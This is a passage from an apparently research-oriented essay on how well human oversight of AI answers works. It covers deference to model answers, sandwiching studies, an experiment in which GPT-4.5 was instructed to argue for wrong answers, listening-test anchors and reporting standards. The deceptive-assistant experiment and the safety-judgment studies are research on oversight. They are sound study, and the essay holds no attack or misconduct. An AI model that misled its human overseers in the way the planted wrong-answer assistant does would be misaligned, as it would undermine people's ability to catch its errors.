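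In general, let m be the model's accuracy, f the share of its correct answers that people follow, and r the share of its errors that they repair. People beat deference only if they repair more answers than they spoil:

(1 − m)r > m(1 − f)

When a model is right 75% of the time, people overseeing it do better than simply trusting it only if the share of errors they repair is more than three times the share of correct answers they reject. Participants in the GPT-3.5 experiment repaired 37.5% of the errors (72 answers), but their overall score of 71% implies that they rejected about 18% of the correct answers (about 100).

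The table shows how the requirement changes as the model improves.

| Model's accuracy | Accuracy of people who follow 85% of correct answers and repair 30% of errors | Errors they must repair to match the model if they reject 15% of its correct answers | The same if they reject only 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | 15% | 2% |
| 75% | 71% | 45% | 6% |
| 90% | 79.5% | impossible | 18% |
| 95% | 82% | impossible | 38% |
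| 99% | 84% | impossible | impossible |

The people in the second column never get worse at judging answers, but they do better than a model that is right half the time and worse than any model that is right more than two thirds of the time. With a very accurate model, even rare false alarms lower accuracy by more than catching every error could raise it.

An overall score can therefore conceal the quality of the oversight. If a model is right 90% of the time, a group that accepts every answer scores 90%. A group that accepts 96% of the correct answers and corrects 36% of the errors also scores 90%. If deceptive answers lowered the model's accuracy to 50%, the first group would fall to 50% and the second to 66%. Reporting each group's accuracy on the model's errors separately would have revealed this difference beforehand.

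### Twenty minutes of online research

The participants in the first experiment could consult only the model, and they spent only about seven minutes on each question. For their main study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks for at least $840. The questions covered much the same subjects, with surgery as the medical topic. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimate. They then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online, without using AI, before giving a final estimate. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

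Half of the participants also received a list of six questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that was not significant. Both groups scored slightly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

The lists of suggestions may have failed because they were poor. Experts reviewed the lists for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the first 67 participants, those with a list did significantly worse than those without one. Among the last 39, who earned a $15 bonus per correct answer for up to 45 answers, the two groups did not differ significantly.

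Doing research made participants in both groups more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. In their written comments, participants often treated finding nothing against the answer as evidence for it. One, who had struggled to understand a legal question, settled for the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

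Accepting the model's answer was a reasonable way to earn a bonus for anyone who could not tell which answer was correct and knew the model was usually right. But a verdict reached this way adds no information about the model. Confirmation bias may also be only part of the explanation. The easiest sources to find on the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong may have been misleading, in which case they would have misled an unbiased reader too.

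Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw AI answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 points, compared with 4 for people who saw only the model's answer. If everyone had always deferred to the model, they would all have scored 75%. The AI may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest, but ten people are too few to establish this.

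Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods, and that their results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. They recommend open consultancy as a baseline for future studies, and knew of no published method that had beaten it in tests with human judges and a leading model.

### Dividing the questions between people and AI

Even when a model is more accurate than people, they can improve its results if they make different mistakes. *Human-AI complementarity* means combining human and AI judgments so that the result is better than either alone. One way is to let people decide only the cases where the AI is unsure.

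Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini. An AI fact-checker with a search engine correctly classified 87.7% of them as accurate or inaccurate. Individual raters from Prolific got 75.1% right, and majority votes got 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy from the AI's 87.7% to 89.3%.

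The researchers picked the dividing line after seeing which one worked best, so the figure slightly overstates the method's benefit, though the method also beat the AI alone with a range of other lines. It works because it lowers the deference baseline, which is the score raters would get by simply trusting the AI. On the 280 hard sentences, raters had to beat 60.5% rather than 87.7%.

Jain and colleagues then gave raters help from the fact-checker in nine forms. Raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were up to 86% accurate on hard sentences that the AI had classified correctly, compared with 71% without help. But they did significantly worse than unassisted raters on sentences that the AI had got wrong. Showing only search results and quotes from web pages raised accuracy from 71% to 79% where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong (64%, against 61.5% without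 help). With this help on the hard sentences, the combined accuracy was 91.3%.

Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because the assisted raters worked later than the unassisted ones and many had done the task before. In a final round, the accuracy of individual raters without help had risen from 75% to 83%. Showing raters only the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

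Newer studies on a wider range of tasks have found much smaller gains. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on tests of knowledge, reading and detecting deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, and dividing the questions between people and the model by confidence raised this to only 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying them.

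On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, so people did better than if they had simply trusted it, but by less than one question in a test set of 122. Most of their gain came from accepting good suggestions, as their accuracy rose 17 points where the model was right and a non-significant 5 points where it was wrong.

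### Help that hides the model's errors

The clearest evidence for reporting accuracy on errors separately comes from Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 safety questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. Three people judged each question, and their most common answer was the verdict.

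Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order and with a reason for each. A third group worked through subtasks that Gemini had prepared and, in most cases, filled in. The table compares each kind of help with the model that provided it.

| Help | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Overall accuracy | Deference baseline |
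|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with Sonnet) | 76% | 37% | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 84% | 21% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| None (compared with Gemini) | 78% | 36% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| Subtasks prepared by Gemini | 89% | 22% | 64.5% | 63.4% |

(The first column of percentages and Gemini's baseline follow from other figures that Shi and colleagues give.)

Gemini's help modestly raised people's overall accuracy, putting it above both their unassisted score and the score from simply trusting the model. But they corrected only 22% of the model's errors, instead of 36%. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 90% without help to 85% with Gemini's help and 81% with Sonnet's.

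Offering raters alternatives did not make them more independent. On a test of spotting AI lies, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Choosing at random would have found it at least a third of the time. The raters didn't know which candidate Sonnet preferred, so its reasons for the wrong answer were presumably more convincing. Shi and colleagues treat their comparisons as observational, so differences other than the help may have contributed.

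As models improve, their natural errors also become too rare to study. A model that is right 95% of the time makes two or three errors in 48 questions. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) therefore uses planted defects. In the study, 36 people each oversaw a coding agent on six tasks, two with a hidden defect, two with an obvious one and two with none. The obvious defects serve as a check on the raters, and the tasks without defects can expose people who object to everything. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. People who said they were good at the programming language were better overseers, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

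### Sandwiching with simulated users

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied sandwiching to writing the requirements for a website, a task without a single right answer. Their system breaks the job into small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options, though the user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The two baselines are an ordinary conversation with the model and a coding tool that works from a one-line request. The score is the share of the user's hidden requirements that the final document meets.

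| Model | Coding tool alone | Ordinary conversation | Guided choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The paper's headline result is a 54% improvement over ordinary conversation with Gemini. That conversation did worse than using no oversight, so adding a person to a model doesn't necessarily make a stronger baseline than the model alone. The improvement over Gemini's coding tool working alone is 19%, and the equivalent figure for Claude is 4%.

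The study also used AI models in place of most of the people. In the main comparison, a second model played the non-expert and a third marked the results. Zhou and colleagues checked both substitutes against people and ran a smaller test with human users, but the simulated non-expert had the full list of requirements, and real users usually have a less exact idea of what they want.

### A deliberately bad assistant

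None of these sandwiching experiments gave some participants a deliberately bad assistant to see whether they would notice. Ordinary consultancy comes close, since the consultant is wrong half the time, but it is meant as a comparison for debate.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology students answered 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. For the first four, the experimenters told the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The students' instructions warned them that the model might not always be correct.

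Some students found out the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% of those with the always-right assistant adopted its answer, compared with 61% of those with the always-wrong one. In a second experiment without this feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%, so four wrong answers in a row had barely reduced the assistant's influence.

The fifth question in those experiments was one that the student had been unsure about. A third experiment, with 420 students, instead used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued against the right answer. With feedback, the previously helpful assistant talked 67% of students out of their correct answer, and the previously unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

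Students could resist some false claims about subjects on which they had firm views. In the second experiment, when an assistant disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, 83% adopted the always-right assistant's answer and 53% adopted the always-wrong one's. But they didn't conclude that the always-wrong assistant was unreliable, so it could still mislead them on questions they were unsure about.

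These results also suggest that the answers Bowman's participants saw after every question may have mattered more than Bowman and colleagues thought. They found that accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work, and took this as a sign that feedback had taught participants little. But the students adjusted their trust within four questions. Learning that fast would end early in a series of 100 questions, so comparing the two halves would miss most of it.

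A deliberately weak assistant would have been especially useful in the study with online research. People with GPT-4's answers were right about 74% of the time and people without them 73%, but overall accuracy can't show whether the first group did their own research or trusted the model. Suppose a third group had received answers that were right only half the time and had been told, like the first group, that the answers were mostly correct. People who relied on their own research would still have scored about 73%. People who followed 85% of the correct answers and overrode 30% of the errors would have scored 57.5%. The size of the drop would have measured how much people depended on the model.

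Researchers have to deceive such a group, so participants need to consent to some deception in advance and learn the correct answers afterwards, as Jones and colleagues arranged. Researchers also need to choose the assistant's error rate carefully. On questions with two options, an assistant that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because anyone who notices can choose the opposite answer and score 100%. That strategy doesn't work if the assistant is right half the time, so people can avoid being misled only by judging each answer on its merits.

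## How weak should the baseline be?

The weaker a baseline is, the fewer votes it takes to show that raters can tell it from a real system. Statisticians plan the number of votes around *power*, the chance that a study will detect a difference that really exists. They usually aim for 80%, and count a difference as detected if it is significant at the 5% level. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, explains how to calculate the sample size for a test of a proportion. For a two-way vote in which the better system has a true win rate of p, the usual formula is

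n = [(0.98 + 0.84√(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

| True win rate | Votes needed | Votes needed if a fifth of all votes are random |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7 | 13 |
| 80% | 20 | 32 |
| 70% | 47 | 75 |
| 60% | 190 | 300 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,220 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 7,700 |

In the last column, the win rate is the rate among considered votes. Under the guessing model, random votes lower a 55% win rate to 54%, which raises the number of votes needed by about 440.

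(The formula is an approximation and is too optimistic for tiny samples. With seven votes, the real system has to win all seven to reach significance, which happens only 70% of the time. An exact calculation gives nine.)

A successful comparison with a weak baseline doesn't show that a study has enough votes to detect a small improvement. The invented company with the news summariser needed only a handful of votes to show that its raters preferred real summaries to random sentences, but its 400 votes on the new and old programs were far too few. If the new program's true win rate was 52%, the company had about one chance in eight of detecting the improvement.

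Nine votes are enough to show that the raters aren't all guessing, but not that few of them are. If a hopeless baseline loses all 60 of 60 comparisons, its true win rate is probably no more than 5%. A random vote favors the baseline half the time, so at most about 10% of the votes were random. Halving that limit takes twice as many votes. After the first few hundred, more votes against a hopeless baseline add little, and it would be more useful to collect them against a stronger one.

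### Anchors in listening tests

Audio engineers have used weak baselines of more than one strength for decades. Their standard method for comparing systems of middling quality is MUSHRA, short for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor". The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, sets the rules in *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015).

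The listener can switch freely between an original recording, labelled as such, and several unlabelled versions of it. Most of these come from the systems under test. One is the original again, called the *hidden reference*. At least two are *anchors*, copies with the high frequencies filtered out. The low anchor keeps only frequencies below 3.5 kHz, roughly what an old telephone line carries, and the middle anchor keeps those below 7 kHz. The listener scores every unlabelled version from 0 (bad) to 100 (excellent).

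These limits match the circuits broadcasters use for coordinating staff and for commentary, so the anchors show how a new system compares with familiar levels of quality. Using two anchors also shows whether listeners can place something between terrible and perfect. Under ITU guidance, new low and middle anchors should be about 20 to 30 points apart.

The ITU excludes a listener who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the recordings, or who scores the middle anchor above 90 on more than 15%. If over a quarter of listeners score the middle anchor above 90 on a recording, the filter probably did little audible damage to it, and nobody should be excluded because of that recording. Neither exclusion rule uses the low anchor, so listeners are excluded only for missing moderate faults or hearing faults that aren't there.

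*Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality* (2026) tested whether adjusting cleaned-up speech to please automatic quality predictors also pleased people. Eleven listeners gave the anchor an average of 1.6 and the hidden reference 99.9, so they were clearly paying attention. They also scored one of the two unadjusted systems 8.5 points above the other, a significant difference, so the test could detect a fairly small gap between real systems. That sensitivity matters more than the attention check because the study reported a null result, with none of the adjusted versions sounding better than its original.

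### Where fixed anchors fail

The standard anchors suit systems whose main fault is muffled sound. Modern speech synthesis has other faults, such as odd rhythm and mispronounced words, and several researchers have complained that the anchors no longer suit it.

Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) collected 246,000 ratings of synthetic speech in Hindi and Tamil from 492 listeners for *Rethinking MUSHRA*. For the Hindi test, they made an anchor in much the usual way, by muffling the human recording. It scored 71, higher than all three synthesis systems (64 to 68). Listeners evidently cared more about the human speaker's natural rhythm and intonation than about the missing high frequencies. A baseline meant to be weak can't serve as a check on the raters if it beats every system under test.

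For Tamil, the researchers made a worse anchor from one system's output. They flattened its pitch, slowed it down and added mispronunciations, and in a fifth of the samples they also skipped and repeated words. The anchor scored 20. The real systems scored 65 to 71, much as in Hindi, so Varadhan and colleagues concluded that very bad anchors seem to have no effect on the other scores and that researchers could save money by leaving anchors out. The evidence is thin, because the two tests used different languages and different listeners. Having no effect on the other scores is also an odd reason to drop an anchor, because a rater check should expose careless listeners without changing those scores.

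Their objection to the exclusion rule is stronger. The rule is based on the assumption that the human recording is the best version, but when other listeners compared the Tamil samples in pairs, they slightly preferred one synthesis system to the human. A listener who gives the hidden reference 85 may therefore be judging accurately. When the researchers applied stricter versions of the rule to the Hindi data, the order of the systems stayed the same, but the human recording's score rose and the systems' scores fell, because the rule was selecting listeners who shared that assumption.

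Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, go further and say that a true MUSHRA test for synthetic speech doesn't exist, because the field has no anchors. Without anchors, a score of 70 means something only relative to the other systems in the same test. Some researchers drop the anchor. For example, *Ready to Speak* (2026) compared texts that different AI models had written to be read aloud, all in the same synthetic voice, so a muffled recording would have been irrelevant.

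A better remedy is to give the anchor the same kind of faults as the systems being tested. Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025), in *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, tested codecs, programs that compress speech for transmission. In a pilot, crowd workers found it harder to judge quality when the anchor was muffled, because the codecs' faults were of a different kind. The researchers replaced it with speech that an ordinary codec had compressed very heavily. They also changed the exclusion rules. A listener fails a question by scoring the anchor above the hidden reference, or by giving every version except the anchor the same score. The second condition catches people who notice the anchor and then stop listening. Listeners who fail more than a fifth of the questions are excluded.

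### What a very bad item does to the other scores

People who score items on a scale tend to use the whole scale, however good or bad the items are. Psychologists call this *range-equalising bias*. In a set of excellent recordings, the worst gets a low mark. If the set also includes a dreadful recording, that one gets the low mark, and the others get higher marks that are closer together.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured the effect by removing weak systems. They took an earlier test in which listeners had rated 187 sources of speech from 1 to 5, including old synthesisers, new ones and some human recordings, and ran new tests with only the top 93, 46, 23 and 11. In the test with 11, the lowest-ranked system scored 1.28 points lower than it had in the original test. Many listeners now gave a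 1 to at least one of the 11, which nobody had done when the weaker systems were present.

The weak systems had also hidden differences among the good ones. In the original test, only 2 of the 55 possible pairs among the top eleven differed significantly. In the new test, which included only those eleven, 25 did. Some of this increase may be an artefact, because the new test had 24 listeners who each rated sixteen samples per system, while the original had 304 who each rated one. Repeated ratings from the same person are not fully independent. But the new listeners could also use the whole scale for eleven systems, while the earlier ones had to leave room for 176 worse or similar ones.

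The mix of items matters as well as the range. In *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias* (2015), Zieliński had 120 listeners rate filtered copies of one jazz-rock recording. Half of them heard a set in which most copies were good, and half heard one in which most were bad. Both sets had the same best and worst copies and the same middle anchor, which scored up to 27.3 points higher in the mostly bad set. Listeners had spread their scores evenly along the scale, which pushed the anchor up when most of the other copies were below it. In *Exploring Stimulus Spacing Bias in MUSHRA Listening Tests* (2025), Balyka and Zielinski tested more than 120 further listeners and found that this bias distorts the scale more than the quality labels printed along it do.

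Some experimenters use anchors to correct for differences in how people use the scale. *A Large-Scale Database and Predictive Model of Listener-Rated Ease of Speech Understanding* (2026) reports ratings of hearing aids in which two of the six items on every screen were hidden anchors, one bad and one good. The researchers rescaled each session's ratings so that the anchors' average scores matched those across all sessions. This corrects for a listener who uses only the top half of the scale. It would not have closed Zieliński's gap, because the best and worst copies scored about the same in both sets and only the scores of the copies in between differed.

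The safest course in an AI evaluation is to include few hopeless items and show the same ones to every rater, so that any distortion is at least equal. One of the six chatbots that Ji and colleagues gave every worker was damaged, so it may have raised the real chatbots' scores and brought them closer together, but it gave none of them an advantage. Two-way votes largely avoid the problem because raters only pick the better answer and don't score answers on a scale.

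A better anchor can help a test distinguish between systems, within limits. In *MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025), listeners rated four high-quality codecs alongside either a poor anchor or a somewhat better one. With the better anchor, all the codecs scored lower and the differences among three of them grew, but the difference between the best two shrank. Lechler and Balić advise choosing anchors and references that closely bound the expected quality range. They could not explain why, in one version of the test, changing the anchor also reversed the order of two codecs.

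### Ranking many systems against one opponent

Automated evaluations, where an AI model picks the better of two answers, also use anchors. Comparing every pair of 22 models takes 231 match-ups, so popular benchmarks compare each model with a single anchor and rank the models by their win rates against it. Many use a very strong or very weak model as the anchor.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, March 2026) tested how the choice of baseline affects model rankings. Five AI judges each compared every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, which gave a full ranking for each judge. The researchers then recomputed the rankings using each model in turn as the only baseline. They measured how well each new ranking matched the full one with Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

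With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, with a tau of 0.96. The worst was o3, the strongest of the 22 models, with 0.82. Llama 4 Maverick, near the bottom of the ranking, was almost as bad at 0.83. The pattern was the same with the other judges.

The reason is that o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. A prompt on which everyone loses reveals nothing about which of the losers is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if their results against the anchor differ. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor, and 61% with the best choice, the smaller o3 Mini. By their calculation, detecting a 55% win rate takes 617 informative prompts, so o3 would require about 1,370 in total, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has. (Their 617 is lower than the 780 above because they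 tested for a difference in one direction only.)

A baseline that nearly always loses causes the same problem. Suppose A beats it 99% of the time and B beats it 98%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A should beat B in 67% of direct contests, but this large advantage produces a difference of only one percentage point against the baseline. The table gives the number of votes needed to detect this advantage with 80% power.

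| How A and B are compared | Total votes, none random | Total votes, a fifth random |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 70 | 110 |
| Each against an opponent as good as B | 260 | 420 |
| Each against the hopeless baseline | 4,600 | 49,000 |

This arithmetic depends only on win rates, so it applies to human raters too. Random votes make the problem worse. When the hopeless baseline wins only 1% or 2% of considered votes, most of its wins come from people who voted without reading, and those votes obscure the difference between A and B. Human raters also cost more than AI judges, so each wasted comparison is more expensive.

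The study's percentages don't apply to other evaluations, since they depend on its 22 models and on judges who graded each win as slight or clear. A good anchor also doesn't make an AI judge agree with people. DeepSeek-v3's full ranking had a tau of only 0.50 with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. The advice applies to ranking systems, not to checking raters.

The anchor also has to be of middling strength among the systems being tested. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that an evaluation of only the strongest models needs a stronger anchor, which must change as the models do. They recommend against using a single anchor when there are three models or fewer, because comparing every pair then requires no more comparisons, or when there is an obvious system to compare against, such as the method that a new one is meant to replace.

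### A graded series

An experimenter can use several baselines, from trivial to nearly as good as the system being tested, to learn both whether raters are paying attention and how much they notice. Image researchers already work this way. According to *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021), the makers of image-quality datasets usually try to cover the whole range, from copies very close to the original to severely distorted ones. Raters' accuracy on the easy comparisons shows whether they are paying attention, and the point where their accuracy falls to chance marks the smallest fault they can see.

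The steps should resemble the faults of real systems. Muffled speech was a poor anchor for codecs because it didn't resemble theirs. Raters who notice grammatical errors can miss factual ones, so each kind of fault needs its own series of steps.

In an example with invented numbers, the summariser company might check that the new program's summaries are correct, then pair each with a weaker version. Raters would vote on 200 pairs at each level of weakness, mixed in with the ordinary comparisons.

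| Weaker version | Votes for the correct summary | Win rate | Share of votes in which the rater noticed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three random sentences from the article | 190 of 200 | 95% | 90% |
| Every third sentence missing | 172 of 200 | 86% | 72% |
| Main conclusion reversed | 156 of 200 | 78% | 56% |
| One wrong number | 116 of 200 | 58% | 16% |
| One minor qualification missing | 102 of 200 | 51% | 2% |

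The last column is calculated as if raters who don't notice the fault choose at random. If 16% notice and the other 84% split evenly, the correct summary wins 16% + 42% = 58% of comparisons.

The top row suggests that about 10% of the votes were careless. That can't account for the fourth row, where raters noticed the wrong number only about 18% of the time even with those votes excluded. They are reading the answers without checking the figures. The bottom row is indistinguishable from guessing, although 200 votes are too few to rule out a true win rate as high as 58%. Instead of collecting equal numbers of votes at every level, the company could have collected only 60 for the top row and used the other 140 for the bottom.

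The series changes what the 52% against the old summariser means. Suppose the old program puts a wrong number in 25% of its summaries and the new one in only 5%, and they are otherwise equally good. Only the old summary will contain a wrong number in 23.75% of pairs, and only the new one in 3.75%. Raters favour the correct summary by 8 points in those pairs and are evenly split in the rest, so the new program's expected win rate is

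50% + 8% × (23.75 − 3.75)/100 = 51.6%

A result of 52% is therefore about what the company should expect from a program that makes a fifth as many errors. The true figure may be even closer to 50%, because a wrong number is easier to notice when the two summaries are otherwise identical than when they differ. Confirming a 51.6% win rate would take about 7,700 votes. It would be much cheaper to pay someone to check the numbers in a few hundred summaries against the articles.

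## What should an oversight experiment report about its baselines?

Readers can judge whether a baseline was too weak or too strong only if the researchers describe it and give its score. Many published evaluations leave out much more basic facts. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, looked for human evaluations of language systems that other laboratories could repeat. They began with 116 suitable papers, but fewer than 5% could be repeated from public information alone. In 59 papers, they couldn't tell how many people had taken part. They emailed every paper's authors, but only 39% replied and only 20 supplied enough detail. Some had changed jobs and not kept their files. Five of the six experiments they finally chose to repeat had flaws that made them doubt whether a repeat was worthwhile.

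Papers still report little about how they run human evaluations. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer AI-written texts. It looked for 20 items a paper could report, counting any mention as reported, and the median paper reported seven. Only 22% described a procedure for ensuring the quality of the ratings, and 6% filtered their data, for example with attention checks. None used a power calculation to decide how many ratings to collect.

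### What existing guidance covers

The most detailed guidance for this kind of study is the Human Evaluation Datasheet, or HEDS, a long form that researchers fill in about a single experiment. Shimorina and Belz introduced it in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), and Belz and Thomson revised it in *HEDS 3.0* (2024). They recommend completing it before the experiment starts. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) selects twenty of its questions for researchers to settle in advance, including those on statistical power and quality checks.

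Both versions of the datasheet have a tick-box for automatic quality checks. The example beside it is a rater check, which gives evaluators outputs already known to be good or bad. A text box follows for details of the method, but the quality assurance questions don't cover how the raters scored those outputs. A researcher could answer all of them without revealing that the raters had preferred the bad ones.

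The revision also made exclusions harder to see. The 2021 form required the total number of evaluators who took part, but Belz and Thomson tell researchers to leave out anyone they later excluded. Ji and colleagues, who used a damaged chatbot to filter their raters, had 249 people do the work in their first run but would report only 173 under the revised instructions.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, covers a different kind of baseline, the scores of people who take the same test as the model. It requires testers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how they scored. A company without a human baseline must explain why. The standard has little bearing on whether raters can judge an AI's answers, because these participants serve as a comparison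 for the model. Even for this kind of baseline, researchers seldom describe the conditions under which people took the test. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests of AI models that interpret images. Of the 49 with a human baseline, 47 gave a score, but only one mentioned a time limit.

The closest guidance for oversight experiments is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which covers one weak baseline, the unassisted judge. It recommends a standard form for claims that includes the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison condition, and the effect size with its uncertainty interval. A claim that can't be written in this form probably goes beyond the evidence.

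Without a rater check, an experiment can give very different results when it is repeated with new raters. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which two people looked for errors in definitions of scientific terms written by three AI systems. In the original study, at least one of the two found an error in 38% of the first system's definitions, 52% of the second's and 86% of the third's. When another laboratory repeated the study with a new pair, the figure was 78% for all three systems.

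The published figures imply that the second pair agreed with each other on about 76% of the definitions. Two people flagging errors at random, just as often, would have agreed on about 55%, so the second pair were not simply guessing. They may have been stricter about what counts as an error, or the first pair may have missed some errors. The organisers asked AI models to do the same task, and the models ranked the systems as the first pair had. The organisers could have tested the raters more directly by adding some definitions with planted errors and some that an expert had confirmed were correct. This would have shown whether any raters were too strict, flagging correct definitions, or too lenient, passing planted errors.

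### What to report

A tick-box is too little for an experiment whose conclusion depends on the judges. Each of the following items prevents a particular mistake.

1. *Why the researchers chose the baseline, how they built it and what score they predicted.* A prediction or pass mark set beforehand, like Jones and Bergen's for ELIZA in 2024, makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. The description should include the exact prompt and model version, because GPT-4o's weakness as a baseline in their later test came mostly from its prompt.

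2. *Counts and intervals as well as percentages.* ELIZA's early lead over GPT-3.5 made headlines, but the 95% intervals for their pass rates, 17% to 39% and 5% to 35%, overlap widely.

3. *Results for each group of raters.* An average can hide a disagreement, such as the gap of almost 20 points between undergraduates and people from Prolific in LLaMa's win rate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the groups in advance, for example by skill or experience with AI. Researchers who try enough groupings afterwards will find a difference by chance.

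4. *The baseline's score beside every headline score.* Otherwise readers may not notice that a large improvement, like Zhou and colleagues' with Gemini, was over a baseline that did worse than no oversight. The deference baseline belongs here too.

5. *Accuracy when the model is right and when it is wrong.* The overall figure alone can suggest that oversight has improved when people are catching fewer of the model's errors, as happened with Gemini's help in the study by Shi and colleagues.

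6. *The judges' accuracy before they received any help.* Without this, nobody could have seen that Carro and colleagues' two groups had unequal starting points. If a separate group works without help, researchers also need to check that nobody in it used a chatbot anyway.

7. *The rules for excluding raters, fixed in advance, with results before and after exclusion.* Otherwise, researchers can try several rules and keep the one that gives the best result, and readers can't tell what the exclusions changed.

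*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) is a good model for the last item. The researchers registered their exclusion rules beforehand, then recalculated their main results without people who had passed those rules but still looked suspicious. They couldn't do this for two of their hypotheses under the strictest rule, because the anonymised data no longer included the results of a bot-detection test. Anyone who shares data should therefore keep a column for each check. (The comparison also leaves out people who failed the attention checks, because the survey removed them automatically.)

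### A baseline that never wins

A score of 0% seems to prove that every judge was paying attention, but it may only mean that there were few trials. If the baseline's true win rate is p, the chance that it loses all n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as the upper end of a 95% interval for the probability of an event that never happened in n trials. (The 3 is approximately −ln 0.05.) If a baseline loses 100 times out of 100, its true win rate may still be as high as about 3%, and up to 6% of the verdicts, twice that share, could be guesses.

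| Trials, all lost by the baseline | Highest plausible win rate | Highest plausible share of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 30 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

The rule is slightly too cautious for small numbers, so the first two rows use the exact formula. One win in 100 trials raises the highest plausible share of guesses from 6% to about 9%.

These figures treat every trial as independent, which is wrong if a few judges do most of the guessing. Suppose ten judges see the baseline ten times each and never choose it. Someone who guessed every time would have about one chance in 1,000 of avoiding it ten times, so none of these ten was guessing throughout. But ten people are a small sample of everyone the researchers might have hired, and up to 26% of that group could be habitual guessers, as in the first row of the table. A report should therefore give the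 number of judges as well as the number of trials.

### Using the same checks twice

Researchers who use a set of easy questions to remove careless raters are reasoning in a circle if they then cite the remaining raters' scores on those questions as evidence that those raters are careful.

Suppose 200 raters each answer four easy two-option questions, and the researchers remove anyone who makes a mistake. Fifty of the raters guess on everything. The other 150 guess on one question in ten and get the rest right. About 3 of the 50 guessers and 122 of the others will pass. The 125 who remain have 500 correct answers out of 500 because the researchers removed everyone else. The 3/n rule would put their share of guesses at no more than 1.2%, but the true figure is about 12%.

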